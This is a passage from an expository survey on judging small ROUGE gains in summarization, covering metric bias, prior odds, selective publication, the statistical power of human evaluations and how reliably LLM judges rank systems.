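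**Systems tuned on the metric.** The model applies only if a system's ROUGE score is no more inflated than those of the systems used to estimate *r*. Training a system to raise its ROUGE score can violate this condition. Fast-abs-rl, which rewrites selected sentences with a pointer-generator network, was trained with ROUGE-L as a reward. It beats the plain Pointer Generator by 1.36 ROUGE-1 points, for which the model gives a 72% chance of a real gain. But the experts rated its relevance slightly lower (3.52 against 3.55) and its coherence much lower (2.38 against 3.29).

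A ROUGE reward doesn't always do this. ROUGESal, which was trained with a ROUGE reward and rewards for covering key phrases and following logically from the source, beats the Pointer Generator by 0.95 points and has higher ratings for relevance (3.83) and coherence (3.44). If the reward's effect is known, one can subtract it from the gain before using the formula. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the reward alone added 1.82 points to the version without a graph. If none of that reflected better summaries, a 2-point gain with such a reward would count as a gain of 0.18, and its probability of being real would fall from 81% to 53%.

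Even if all the assumptions held, 16 systems are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The variance formula in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* gives the tau of 0.45 a standard error of about 0.15. A 95% interval for tau runs from about 0.16 to 0.74, so the probability that a half-point gain is real could be anywhere from 53% to 72%. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) resampled both systems and articles, which doesn't require assuming normality, and found an even wider interval for ROUGE-2's tau on *SummEval*, from −0.09 to 0.84. They calculated that ROUGE-2 might rank anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs incorrectly, although they considered the extremes unlikely.

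### Why more test articles don't help

The formula does not include the number of test articles. A significance test compares a half-point gap with its sampling error, which is probably about 0.1 points on the full CNN/DailyMail test set. The probability that the gain is real depends instead on the gap's size relative to *b*, which is about 2.3 points and stays almost the same with a larger test set.

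Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how much of a metric's error more data could remove. For each pair of systems, they compared the metric's choice with the human choice and divided the expected rate of disagreement into three parts:

disagreement = *c*₀ × noise + bias + *c*₁ × variance.

*Noise* is the probability that a finite set of human ratings ranks the worse system higher. *Bias* is 1 if the metric would rank the worse system higher with unlimited test documents, and 0 otherwise. *Variance* is the probability that the metric's ranking on a finite test set differs from its ranking with unlimited documents.

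The two multipliers are needed because errors can cancel. If *a* is the probability that the metric picks the right system on a finite test set, *c*₀ is 2*a* − 1. The multiplier *c*₁ is +1 when bias is 0, because variance then causes errors. It is −1 when bias is 1, because variance can then make a metric that is wrong in the long run right by accident.

Suppose system A is truly better, people rate A higher in 90% of repeated studies, and ROUGE scores B higher on 80% of test sets. Then noise is 0.1, bias is 1 and variance is 0.2. ROUGE scores A higher with probability 0.2, so *c*₀ is −0.6. The disagreement is −0.06 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.74. Direct counting gives the same result, because ROUGE scores B higher while people rate A higher with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the reverse happens with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

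Wei and Jia estimated these quantities by resampling the *SummEval* data 10,000 times, treating the average expert rating as the truth. These are some of the results, averaged over 136 pairs of systems:

| Metric | Disagreement | From noise | Bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 29.6% | −0.6% | 29.4% | 0.8% |
| METEOR | 29.6% | 0.4% | 28.7% | 0.5% |
| BERTScore | 33.0% | −0.4% | 33.8% | −0.4% |

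Almost all of ROUGE's error is bias. Even with perfect human ratings and unlimited test articles, ROUGE would rank 40 of the 136 pairs (29.4%) incorrectly. An appendix to the paper gives the error as 22.1% in what should be the same setting. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but even the lower figure is far larger than the error from noise and variance.

These results don't describe ROUGE-1 and relevance exactly. Wei and Jia used ROUGE-4 with up to eleven references per article, and their human score averaged the ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They also averaged over all pairs of systems, including easy ones. For two systems half a point apart, the variance would be larger on 100 articles, because such a small gap can easily reverse. On 11,490 articles the variance would nearly vanish, leaving the bias.

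A metric's bias depends on the task. Wei and Jia estimated BERTScore's bias at only 8.6% and BLEU's at 12.7% on 1,324 pairs of translation systems. A metric that works well for translation may still measure summary quality poorly.

### Prior plausibility

The 59% estimate starts from even odds, which assumes that a reader has no reason to think the new system better or worse before seeing the scores. Readers often do have a reason. The starting odds should be higher for a technique that improved summaries in three earlier human evaluations, and may need to be lower for a small change to the training procedure with no clear rationale.

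In the model, a reader can combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying odds. If *P* is the probability from the formula,

odds after seeing the gap = odds before × *P* / (1 − *P*).

A half-point gain multiplies the odds by 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4. Here are the results for three starting points:

| Probability beforehand | After a gain of 0.5 | After a gain of 1 | After a gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
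| 30% | 38% | 46% | 64% |
| 50% | 59% | 67% | 81% |
| 70% | 77% | 82% | 91% |

When the reported gain is half a point, the probability a reader gave the new system of being better before seeing the result matters more than the score. A reader who started at 30% should still think the new system is probably worse, while one who started at 70% already thought it was probably better.

### Selective publication

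Researchers are more likely to write up an idea that raised the score than one that lowered it. Suppose teams try 100 ideas, of which 30 improve the summaries and 70 make them worse. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every idea moves ROUGE-1 by half a point, up or down, and the direction matches the change in quality 59% of the time.

About 18 of the 30 good ideas raise the score, and so do about 29 (41%) of the 70 bad ones. If the teams publish only the increases, the literature contains 47 papers reporting a gain, and 18 of those gains (38%) are real, as in the first row of the table.

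Publishing the 53 failures would not change this figure for any of the 47 papers, because a reader who knows the gap, and knows that the team tried the idea only once, has the same evidence either way. But someone who has read about 47 successes and no failures may conclude that such ideas usually work, start from a probability of 70% instead of 30%, and put the chance that the next half-point gain is real at 77%, twice the correct figure.

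Hidden attempts weaken the evidence. Suppose that each team tries three versions of its idea and publishes if any of them raises the score. If the three results are independent, 28 of the good ideas and 56 of the bad ones now produce a publishable gain. A published gain then raises the probability that an idea is good from 30% to just 33%. In practice, three versions of one idea probably have similar styles, so ROUGE's bias would affect them similarly and the evidence would weaken less. The calculation also leaves out the inflated score that comes from reporting the best of several runs.

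Nobody knows how strong this selection is in summarization. At least three of the 23 papers that Deutsch and colleagues surveyed report losses, but the survey can't show how many other losses went unpublished.

### The expected size of the real gain

Even when a gain is real, it is probably smaller than the ROUGE scores suggest. Across the fifteen *SummEval* systems with both a ROUGE-1 score and a relevance rating, a system rated one point higher for relevance scores about 3.6 ROUGE-1 points higher on average. Using this figure in reverse, to convert half a point of ROUGE-1 into 0.5/3.6, or 0.14 points of relevance, probably overstates the gain.

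The correct calculation uses the average rise in relevance per point of ROUGE. In the same data, relevance rises by 0.13 points on average for each ROUGE-1 point, so a half-point gain predicts a rise of about 0.06 on the five-point scale. This is the tempting answer multiplied by *r*², which is 0.46 here. A high ROUGE score comes partly from good summaries and partly from a style that happens to match the references, and only the good summaries raise the human rating.

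The uncertainty around that average is much larger than the average. Among pairs with the same ROUGE gap, the relevance gap has a standard deviation of 0.35 points under the model. For a half-point gain in ROUGE, the 95% range for the difference in relevance runs from about −0.6 to +0.75.

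## Confirming a gain with human judges

The direct way to test a half-point gain in ROUGE-1 is to have people judge summaries from both systems. But most human studies are too small to detect the slight difference that such a gain predicts, and two studies can produce different rankings of the same systems if their judges answer different questions.

### What to ask

The ratings that Liu and colleagues collected for twelve CNN/DailyMail systems are part of RoSE, a larger collection of about 22,000 annotated summaries from 28 systems on three datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSum (news articles with one-sentence summaries) and SamSum (chat conversations).

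To build it, the researchers split each reference into single facts, about eleven per CNN/DailyMail reference. This took them around 150 hours. For the test articles, three crowd workers then marked which facts each system's summary contained. For summaries longer than the reference, the length penalty on CNN/DailyMail multiplies the share of matched facts by

e^((1 − *L*/*R*)/2),

where *L* is the length of the summary and *R* the length of the reference. A 75-word summary of an article with a 55-word reference keeps 83% of its score.

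The workers agreed well on these questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.76. When workers from the same pool rated a summary's coverage of the article from 1 to 5, alpha was only 0.22. Judging whether a summary mentions one particular fact leaves little room for taste. But high agreement doesn't show that the facts in the reference are the ones readers want.

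Liu and colleagues tested this by having workers judge the twelve systems' summaries of 100 articles in several ways. The table shows how the system scores from each method correlate with summary length and with the ratings from workers who saw the article.

| What workers compared the summary with | Correlation with length | Correlation with ratings against the article |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they saw only the summary) | 0.83 | 0.93 |
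| The article | 0.88 | – |
| The reference | −0.55 | −0.25 |
| The reference's facts, with length penalty | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The correlation of −0.25 comes from only twelve systems, so its 95% interval is wide, from about −0.72 to 0.38. The true correlation may well be near zero, as the researchers describe it. Either way, judging with a reference clearly measures something different from judging without one.

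One reason is that workers who saw the article gave the references low marks, averaging 2.94, compared with 3.52 for BART and 3.76 for GPT-3, an early large language model. Another is that the workers preferred longer summaries, and the references are shorter on average than any system's summaries.

Workers may also have judged by general taste. Their ratings of each system with the article were almost the same as ratings made without it. For four workers, Liu and colleagues found that a worker's rating of a summary against its article correlated more strongly with that worker's own rating without the article (0.40) than with the other workers' ratings with the article (0.19). This is only suggestive, because a person who is generous in one task will probably be generous in the other, and a summary that seems informative on its own often is.

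Judges can prefer different summaries depending on whether they see the reference or the article, as they did for one football report. According to the reference, Chelsea got no penalty when Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Oscar, and Oscar went off at half-time. A summary by BRIO, a 2022 system, matched 77% of the reference's facts, while GPT-3's matched 33%. GPT-3's summary left out Ospina's name and the half-time substitution but included television pundits' view that the collision deserved a penalty, which isn't in the reference. Workers who saw the reference rated BRIO's summary higher (3.66 against 3.33), and workers who saw the article rated GPT-3's higher (4.00 against 3.33).

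Neither group was wrong, because the right test depends on the paper's claim. If a paper claims that its system selects the same content as CNN/DailyMail's editors, matching facts is the right test. If it claims that readers will find the summaries better, the judges need to see the article, and the two systems' summaries should be about the same length.

### Ratings or paired choices

Judges can rate each summary separately or choose between summaries of the same article. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) compared seven-point ratings with rankings, using 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with its reference summary and summaries from four systems. Sixty crowd workers took part in each experiment. To measure reliability, they repeatedly split the judgments into two halves with no judges or articles in common and correlated the system scores from one half with those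 from the other.

| Question | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Ranking also made more efficient use of workers' time for coherence. It did worse on repetition because most summaries had none, and workers had to rank equally good summaries without being able to declare ties. These reliabilities are high partly because the systems differed a lot, with average coherence ranging from 3.52 to 5.25. They would be lower for two systems of nearly equal quality.

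For a small gain, a paired choice with a tie option is usually the simplest design, but it doesn't show how much better the preferred summaries are. If 52% of judges prefer the new system, the difference could be slight on every article or large on a few. Ratings measure the size of the difference, but they need careful analysis because the step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same to a judge as the step from 4 to 5. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which 68 of 85 papers treated such ratings as ordinary numbers, and a study showing that this lowers statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists.

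### How many judgments

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people has a better than 80% chance of finding a significant preference, while a study of 25 has only about a 30% chance.

A preference of 65 to 35 is very large for two competing summarizers. Suppose that the true split is 52 to 48. Let *p* be the share who prefer the new system. For 80% power at the usual significance level, the number of independent choices needed is

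*n* = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5) ]².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With *p* = 0.52, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.02 gives 70, and 70² is 4,900.

| True preference | Choices needed for 80% power | Power with 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 65 to 35 | 85 | 86% |
| 60 to 40 | 194 | 52% |
| 55 to 45 | 783 | 17% |
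| 52 to 48 | 4,900 | 6% |

If judges see no difference in 30% of cases and split 52 to 48 in the rest, the study needs 7,000 comparisons, up from 4,900 without ties. Even the 4,900 would cost about $3,900 in wages if each took four minutes and judges earned $12 an hour, the rate that Liu and colleagues paid. Some research groups can afford this, but few would spend it on every small gain.

A significant result from a smaller study can greatly exaggerate a gain or even favor the wrong system. With 100 choices, one system needs about 60 votes for the result to be significant. If the true split is 52 to 48, any significant result for the better system will show a lead of at least 20 points when the real lead is 4, and about one in seven significant results will favor the worse system. Card and colleagues warn that such errors can distort a whole literature when researchers publish only their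 significant findings.

Rating studies can also be too small to detect modest gains. Card and colleagues simulated such studies using the variation in several existing datasets of ratings for generated text. In their more typical, high-variance setting, three workers rating 100 items could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the low-variance setting, the same design still could not reliably detect a difference of 0.2 points on the five-point scale. A half-point gain in ROUGE-1 predicts a rise in relevance of only about 0.06.

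### How many documents and judges

The 4,900 choices must also be close to independent, so it matters how the researchers divide them among articles and judges.

Wei and Jia separated two sources of variation in *SummEval*'s expert ratings, after averaging each expert's scores for the four qualities. The true quality of a system's summaries varied from article to article with a standard deviation of 0.655 points, while an expert's rating of a given summary varied around its true quality with a standard deviation of only 0.293. If three experts rate one summary, their average has a variance of 0.655² + 0.293²/3, or 0.46. Having each expert rate a different summary takes the same number of ratings but reduces the variance to (0.655² + 0.293²)/3, or 0.17.

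Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion from their own data. For a fixed number of judgments, studies with one judgment per summary had more power than studies with several. Card and colleagues recommend more workers per item, but they were working with a fixed set of items, where adding workers increases the total number of judgments. Extra judgments always help, but they help most on new articles, and CNN/DailyMail has enough test articles to use a different one for each of the 4,900 choices. Having several judges see a small number of the same summaries is still useful for checking whether they understood the instructions.

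Too few judges can ruin a study however many articles it covers. People differ in what they like, and one who prefers the new system's style will vote for it again and again. Suppose the average preference is 52 to 48 and individual leanings vary around it with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a fairly modest spread. This is the approximate power of 4,900 choices if the analysis takes these leanings into account:

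| Judges | Choices per judge | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 490 | 10 | 77% |
| 50 | 98 | 51% |
| 10 | 490 | 20% |

An analysis that ignores judges' leanings will produce false positives. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems, using the variation among their own workers. When the same three people judged all 100 articles, ordinary significance tests found a difference in about 40% of the studies, instead of the expected 5%. Their survey of summarization papers from 2017 to 2019 suggests that many published results carry this risk. Only 26 of 95 human studies described their design in full, and almost all of those had a few people judge every summary.

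Steen and Markert suggest two remedies. The first is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much judges differ in strictness and in their preferences among systems, and how much results vary by article, then widens the margin of error accordingly. The second is to give each group of judges its own block of articles, average the scores in each block, and run an ordinary test on the averages. This is simpler, but researchers have to plan for it before they recruit judges, and the blocks will not stay separate on a crowdsourcing site where workers can take as many tasks as they like.

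### What 500 articles can settle

RoSE is large enough to show how these limits affect real summarizers. Liu and colleagues drew repeated samples of articles from its CNN/DailyMail data and tested each pair of systems for a significant difference in matched facts. They estimated the test's power by counting how often they found one. With the 50 to 100 articles that most studies use, power reached 0.80 only for pairs more than 5 points apart in ROUGE-1 recall. For pairs 1 to 2 points apart, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500.

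These figures may be optimistic, because the method treats the differences observed in the 500 articles as the true ones. Extrapolating from the 0.50 suggests that a study would need about 1,000 articles to reach a power of 0.80 for gaps of 1 to 2 points. If the difference in matched facts shrinks in proportion to the ROUGE gap, a gap of half a point would take around 9,000. That is a rough guess, and it concerns recall, whereas papers usually report F1. It is still of the same order as the number calculated for a preference of 52 to 48.

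One comparison in RoSE, between BRIO-Ext and MatchSum, resembles a typical published gain. Both systems choose from the same candidate summaries, which are combinations of sentences from the article, but they use different ranking models.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Facts matched | Facts matched, with length penalty | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO-Ext | 44.44 | 41.72% | 33.58% | 73.7 |
| MatchSum | 43.84 | 42.50% | 33.69% | 75.0 |

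BRIO-Ext leads by 0.60 ROUGE-1 points, slightly more than the average gain in the survey by Deutsch and colleagues. But its summaries match 0.78 percentage points fewer of the reference's facts, or about one fewer fact in every eleven articles. Applying the length penalty removes nearly all of this difference.

In a study several times larger than usual, a gain of ordinary size in ROUGE came with no visible gain in content. This doesn't establish that ROUGE picked the wrong system, because the two systems are among the 11 closest of the 66 pairs in matched facts, and 500 articles are too few to establish such a small difference in either direction. One possible reason for the result is that BRIO learns from candidate summaries that its developers ranked by ROUGE, so its ranking model may have learned to pick sentences that share more words with the reference without conveying more of its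 facts.

### When a metric beats a small human study

Wei and Jia imagined a perfect annotator to find the limits of human evaluation. This annotator gives every text the average score it would get from unlimited ordinary judges, but would still need to make many judgments, because a system's outputs vary in quality and any sample of them is noisy. On the 100-point scale used in translation contests, detecting a 1-point difference would take at least 10,000 judgments. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in the 2019 contest were less than 3 points apart.

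Wei and Jia set a stricter target than 80%: a 95% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual significance level. The standard formula is then

judgments per system = 26 × (standard deviation / difference)².

With the standard deviation of 0.655 from *SummEval*, it gives these numbers for summaries:

| Difference on the five-point scale | Perfect judgments per system |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 280 |
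| 0.1 | 1,100 |
| 0.06 | 3,100 |
| 0.02 | 27,900 |

The third row is the rise that a half-point gain in ROUGE-1 predicts. The last row is the difference in relevance between BART and one version of Pegasus, and confirming it would take more articles than the CNN/DailyMail test set has. Judging both systems on the same articles would reduce the number needed in every row, because the formula assumes two separate samples.

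If a metric's bias is small enough, it can identify the better system more reliably than a small group of human judges, because it can score far more texts. Wei and Jia found this in translation, where BERTScore was as accurate as a human study with 600 judgments per system, or a perfect annotator with 300. The advantage is greatest when two systems are close in quality, because a human comparison may then be little better than chance. BERTScore showed a significant difference in more than half of the pairs for which human ratings showed none, although a significant difference can be wrong if the metric is biased.

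The metrics' biases are much larger in summarization, and no metric came near the experts' accuracy there with any number of judgments. However, the comparison favors the experts because their own average ratings were treated as the correct scores.

The standard for a real gain is human judgment averaged over many people and summaries, and a study of 100 choices estimates that average only roughly. If people prefer the better system's summaries 52% of the time, a study of this size will favor the better system 62% of the time, favor the worse one 31% of the time, and tie 7% of the time. For comparison, a half-point gain in ROUGE-1 has a 59% chance of being real under the model in the previous section.

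When a small human study contradicts ROUGE, it makes more sense to combine the two results than to let the judges overrule the metric. Suppose the true preference rate for the new system is either 52% or 48%, and it wins 46 of 100 votes. That result divides the odds that the new system is better by (0.52/0.48)⁸, or 1.9. A half-point ROUGE gain multiplies those odds by 1.4, so if they started even, the new system still has a 43% chance of being better. If it had won 54 votes, the chance would be 73%. With several thousand votes, the ROUGE score would hardly matter.

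### How often researchers ask people

Steen and Markert found that 58 (55%) of 105 papers that introduced a summarization system between 2017 and 2019 included a new human comparison. Liu and colleagues found human evaluations in 39 (71%) of 55 summarization papers from 2022.

More recent figures cover long-form text generation in general. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to classify 9,172 papers from the main language-processing conferences. Its counts imply that 61% of the papers on long-form generation included human evaluation in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The share fell in 2025 because the number of papers on long-form generation more than doubled, while the number with human evaluation grew only from 573 to 872. The percentages are approximate, since people who read 356 of the papers the models had selected found that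 72 did not belong.

Human evaluation studies are still small. In the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full, the median study had 170 samples and three annotators. If each sample were one independent paired choice, a study of that size could reliably detect only a preference of about 61 to 39 or stronger. None of these papers used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and neither did any of the 39 that Liu and colleagues examined. In some papers, the authors judged the summaries themselves, which is risky unless they can't tell which system wrote which summary.

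There is less evidence on whether human evaluations give the same result when repeated. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated part of a 2020 study in which people ranked three explanations for each of 40 fact-checking verdicts by how well they covered the important points. The scores differed slightly, but the main conclusions held. *Systematic Exploration of Dialogue Summarization Approaches for Reproducibility* (2024) repeated several dialogue summarization studies, found discrepancies with the original results, and attributed them partly to variation among judges.

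Two examples can't establish a success rate, and many older studies are impossible to repeat. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites 2023 work in which Belz and colleagues identified missing information, unresponsive authors and experimental flaws as the obstacles. Even careful studies with different judges could continue to disagree if a text has no objective quality to measure, a possibility raised in *Natural Language Generation* (2025).

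Researchers could at least make their studies repeatable by publishing the instructions, the summaries and every judgment. Only 4 of the 39 human evaluations from 2022 came with their data.

### A gain that people saw and most metrics missed

In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) report a case where human judges found a clearer difference than the automatic metrics did. They trained BART to imitate summaries written by nine large language models. Part of the training uses a ranking of several summaries of the same article to teach BART which is best. An earlier method, GPTRank, has a language model rank the summaries. SCURank splits them into single facts and scores a summary higher when its facts also appear in many of the others.

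The researchers compared the two versions of BART on 54 CNN/DailyMail articles with newly written references:

| Metric | SCURank | GPTRank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 0.043 |
| ROUGE-2 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 0.317 |
| ROUGE-L | 30.6 | 30.1 | 0.311 |
| BLEURT | 51.7 | 51.4 | 0.448 |
| BERTScore | 70.0 | 69.7 | 0.255 |
| BARTScore | −2.34 | −2.36 | 0.699 |

Three crowd workers rated summaries of 30 articles on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave SCURank's summaries significantly higher marks for faithfulness (p < 0.05) and completeness (p < 0.01). Wang and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics can miss subtle improvements when the summaries are already good.

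The paper describes the metric differences on this dataset as not significant, but by its own figures the ROUGE-1 difference was significant, though it might not remain so after correcting for the six metrics tested. On XSum, all six metrics and the workers' completeness ratings showed a significant gain for SCURank.

The human result is plausible, since SCURank rewards summaries for the facts they contain and the workers rated its summaries as more complete. But 30 articles is a very small sample. The workers also chose between the summaries, with two votes out of three deciding each article. On XSum, SCURank won 12 comparisons, lost 6 and tied 12. Two equally good systems would produce a split between wins and losses at least that uneven about 24% of the time. The completeness ratings are stronger evidence, provided the test accounted for three people rating each summary. If it treated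 their ratings as independent, the p-values are too low.

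## Judging gains scored by a language model

The 4,900 human choices needed to confirm a slight preference would cost about $3,900 in wages. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected 60,000 verdicts from five language models on chatbot answers for about $157. Because the cost is so low, many researchers now use an LLM judge, a large language model that rates texts or chooses the better of two. They can afford far more verdicts this way, but the extra verdicts help only if the judge's preferences resemble people's.

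### How a judge scores a summary

For a rating, the prompt contains the article, one summary, a criterion such as relevance, and a scale. The model replies with a number, and the system's score is the average over all articles. For a paired choice, the prompt contains the article and two summaries, and the model picks the better one. The result is usually a win rate, the share of comparisons a system wins.

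Either method avoids some of ROUGE's worst faults. The judge can compare the summary with the article itself, so a mediocre reference doesn't distort the score. It can also recognize a fair paraphrase that shares few words with the reference, and detect a false sentence even when much of its wording matches.

A judge can still have its own metric bias, for example toward long texts, and its ratings depend on details of the prompt. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had judges rate the *SummEval* summaries on five-point scales numbered 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7, and found that the numbering alone biased the scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compared the instructions that three papers gave their judges for rating fluency on the same data. Only one used the definition given to the human experts, and its prompt confused a lack of fluency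 with disfluency, a speech disorder.

### Judges alongside ROUGE

LLM judges have supplemented ROUGE in summarization papers more than they have replaced it. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text-generation papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. About 95% still used automatic metrics.

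These figures cover 30 tasks, and only 22% of the papers deal with summarization. In those papers, ROUGE and BERTScore remained dominant, while the use of LLM judges grew quickly after 2023. *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of speech summarization research, found that LLM judges had become the second most used metric by 2025.

Yang and colleagues found that only 254 (37%) of the 679 papers that used a language model as a judge compared its verdicts with human judgments. In a hand-annotated subset of papers, the typical correlation between the two was moderately high for overall quality but about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence.

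### How well judges rank summarizers

Early results were no better than ROUGE's. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tried two methods on the RoSE data. GPTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a summary, and G-Eval prompts a model for a rating. Here is Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of systems and the ranking by share of reference facts:

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SamSum |
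|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| GPTScore | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Only G-Eval with GPT-4 did as well as ROUGE-1. Like ROUGE-1, it ranked only six of the eleven closest pairs of CNN/DailyMail systems correctly. G-Eval with GPT-3.5 ranked five of those pairs correctly, and only four of the next eleven closest.

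The comparison favors ROUGE, because ROUGE and the fact counts both depend on the reference. The language models are also long out of date. But the result contradicted earlier successes on *SummEval*, which should also be treated with caution. *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) found that systems with high relevance ratings in *SummEval* also tended to have high coherence ratings (a tau of 0.69), so a metric that measures only relevance can seem to measure coherence. When Ernst and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each system's summaries, the metric that correlated best with coherence still ranked every system above those that had scored significantly lower. They did not test LLM judges, but a judge's correlation with coherence on this data could be misleading for the same reason.

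Newer judges still differ from the *SummEval* experts on individual summaries. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the summaries. According to *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the open models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 matched the experts' rating on only 13% and 25% of summaries, mostly because they were harsher. Harshness doesn't distort a comparison if it affects all systems equally, but the models' rank correlations with the experts were also low, at 0.25 and 0.30.

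Judges do better at ranking whole systems that differ a lot. *CourtPressGER* (2025) evaluated ten model configurations that turned German court decisions into press releases. The judge's scores and the human rankings had a tau of 0.82, so they agreed on 41 of the 45 pairs. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people and LLM judges both preferred human-written references to the summaries of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The references won 66 to 90% of comparisons when people ranked the summaries and 70 to 95% when the models did, and no model judged its own work. The judges evidently didn't favor machine-written text in general, but such a large preference is little evidence of whether they could rank the five models correctly.

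*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) tested whether language-model judges could rank the *SummEval* systems on one quality as experts did, and whether they could pick out the best systems. Tau with the expert ranking was 0.60 with one judge and 10 articles. It rose to 0.71 with nine judges and 50 articles, which means the judges and experts ordered about 86% of pairs of systems the same way. The panel could tell good systems from bad ones but was nearly useless for picking out the best. The judges identified only 23 to 32% of the experts' top three systems, when guessing would have found 19%, and adding judges or articles did not help.

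### Close systems and a change of judge

Research on chat assistants, which has more data, shows the same weakness. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared judges' rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation could exceed 0.90 across all systems, but it fell sharply among systems with similar human ratings. Noise in the human ranking is unlikely to explain the drop, because they excluded pairs whose human ratings were too close to separate statistically.

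Han and Kim tested whether a ranking of systems holds when the judge changes. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons of nine systems and had five models judge each one twice, with the order of the answers swapped. They counted a comparison as a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. The human votes showed a significant preference on 23 pairs of systems. The last column gives the number of these pairs on which the judge also showed a significant preference, and how often it preferred the same system as the human voters.

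| Judge | Tau with human ranking | Same verdict in both orders | Correct preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 83% | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 86% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 88% | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 89% | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 79% | 7 of 14 |

The two best judges agreed with the voters on 34 of the 36 pairs of systems, and the worst agreed on 21. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result. The larger Claude models agreed with the voters less than the small one did, although Han and Kim note that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do. The most consistent judges were not the ones that agreed most with people.

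Collecting more verdicts didn't fix a judge that matched human preferences poorly. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human preference on 22 of 23 pairs with 25 verdicts, which was often fewer than human voters needed. Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs with up to 100 verdicts, and Opus failed on 8.

### Disagreement that more articles cannot remove

Anand's main study measures how much of a judged gain could come from the choice of judge. Its 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) answered questions from three general chat benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems scored very differently on it. Nine judges rated each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, about 350,000 judgments in all.

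Anand divides the variation in these ratings into components. Some systems are better than others, some items (the test questions) are harder, and some judges are stricter. There are also interactions: a system may do unusually well on certain items, or a judge may like one system more than the other judges do. When two systems answer the same items for the same judges, hard items and strict judges affect both equally and cancel out. The interactions remain, so each system's average has the error variance

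*v* = *v*ₛᵢ/*n*ᵢ + *v*ₛⱼ/*n*ⱼ + *v*ₛᵢⱼ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + *v*ₑ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ),

where *n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ and *n*ᵣ are the numbers of items, judges and repeated runs. The first three variances belong to the interactions of system and item, system and judge, and all three together. The last, *v*ₑ, is the variation between runs. A difference between two systems has twice this variance, so

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2*v*).

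The number of items appears in every term except *v*ₛⱼ/*n*ⱼ. Suppose two summarizers are equally good, but one judge scores the first 0.3 points higher on average because of its style. Testing on more articles will only make the estimate of that 0.3 more precise. A different judge might score the second summarizer 0.2 points higher, and the only way to find out is to use more than one judge.

MT-Bench shows how quickly extra items stop helping. Anand reports the first two rows below, and the others follow from the published variances, with one run per judge:

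| Judges | Items | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.47 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.28 |

Adding a second judge reduces uncertainty here as much as adding 970 items. Researchers typically overlook this benefit because, as *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) points out, they treat the judge as perfectly accurate and account only for sampling noise. Anand calculates that a bootstrap over items alone makes the margin of error 1.3 to 2.8 times too small.

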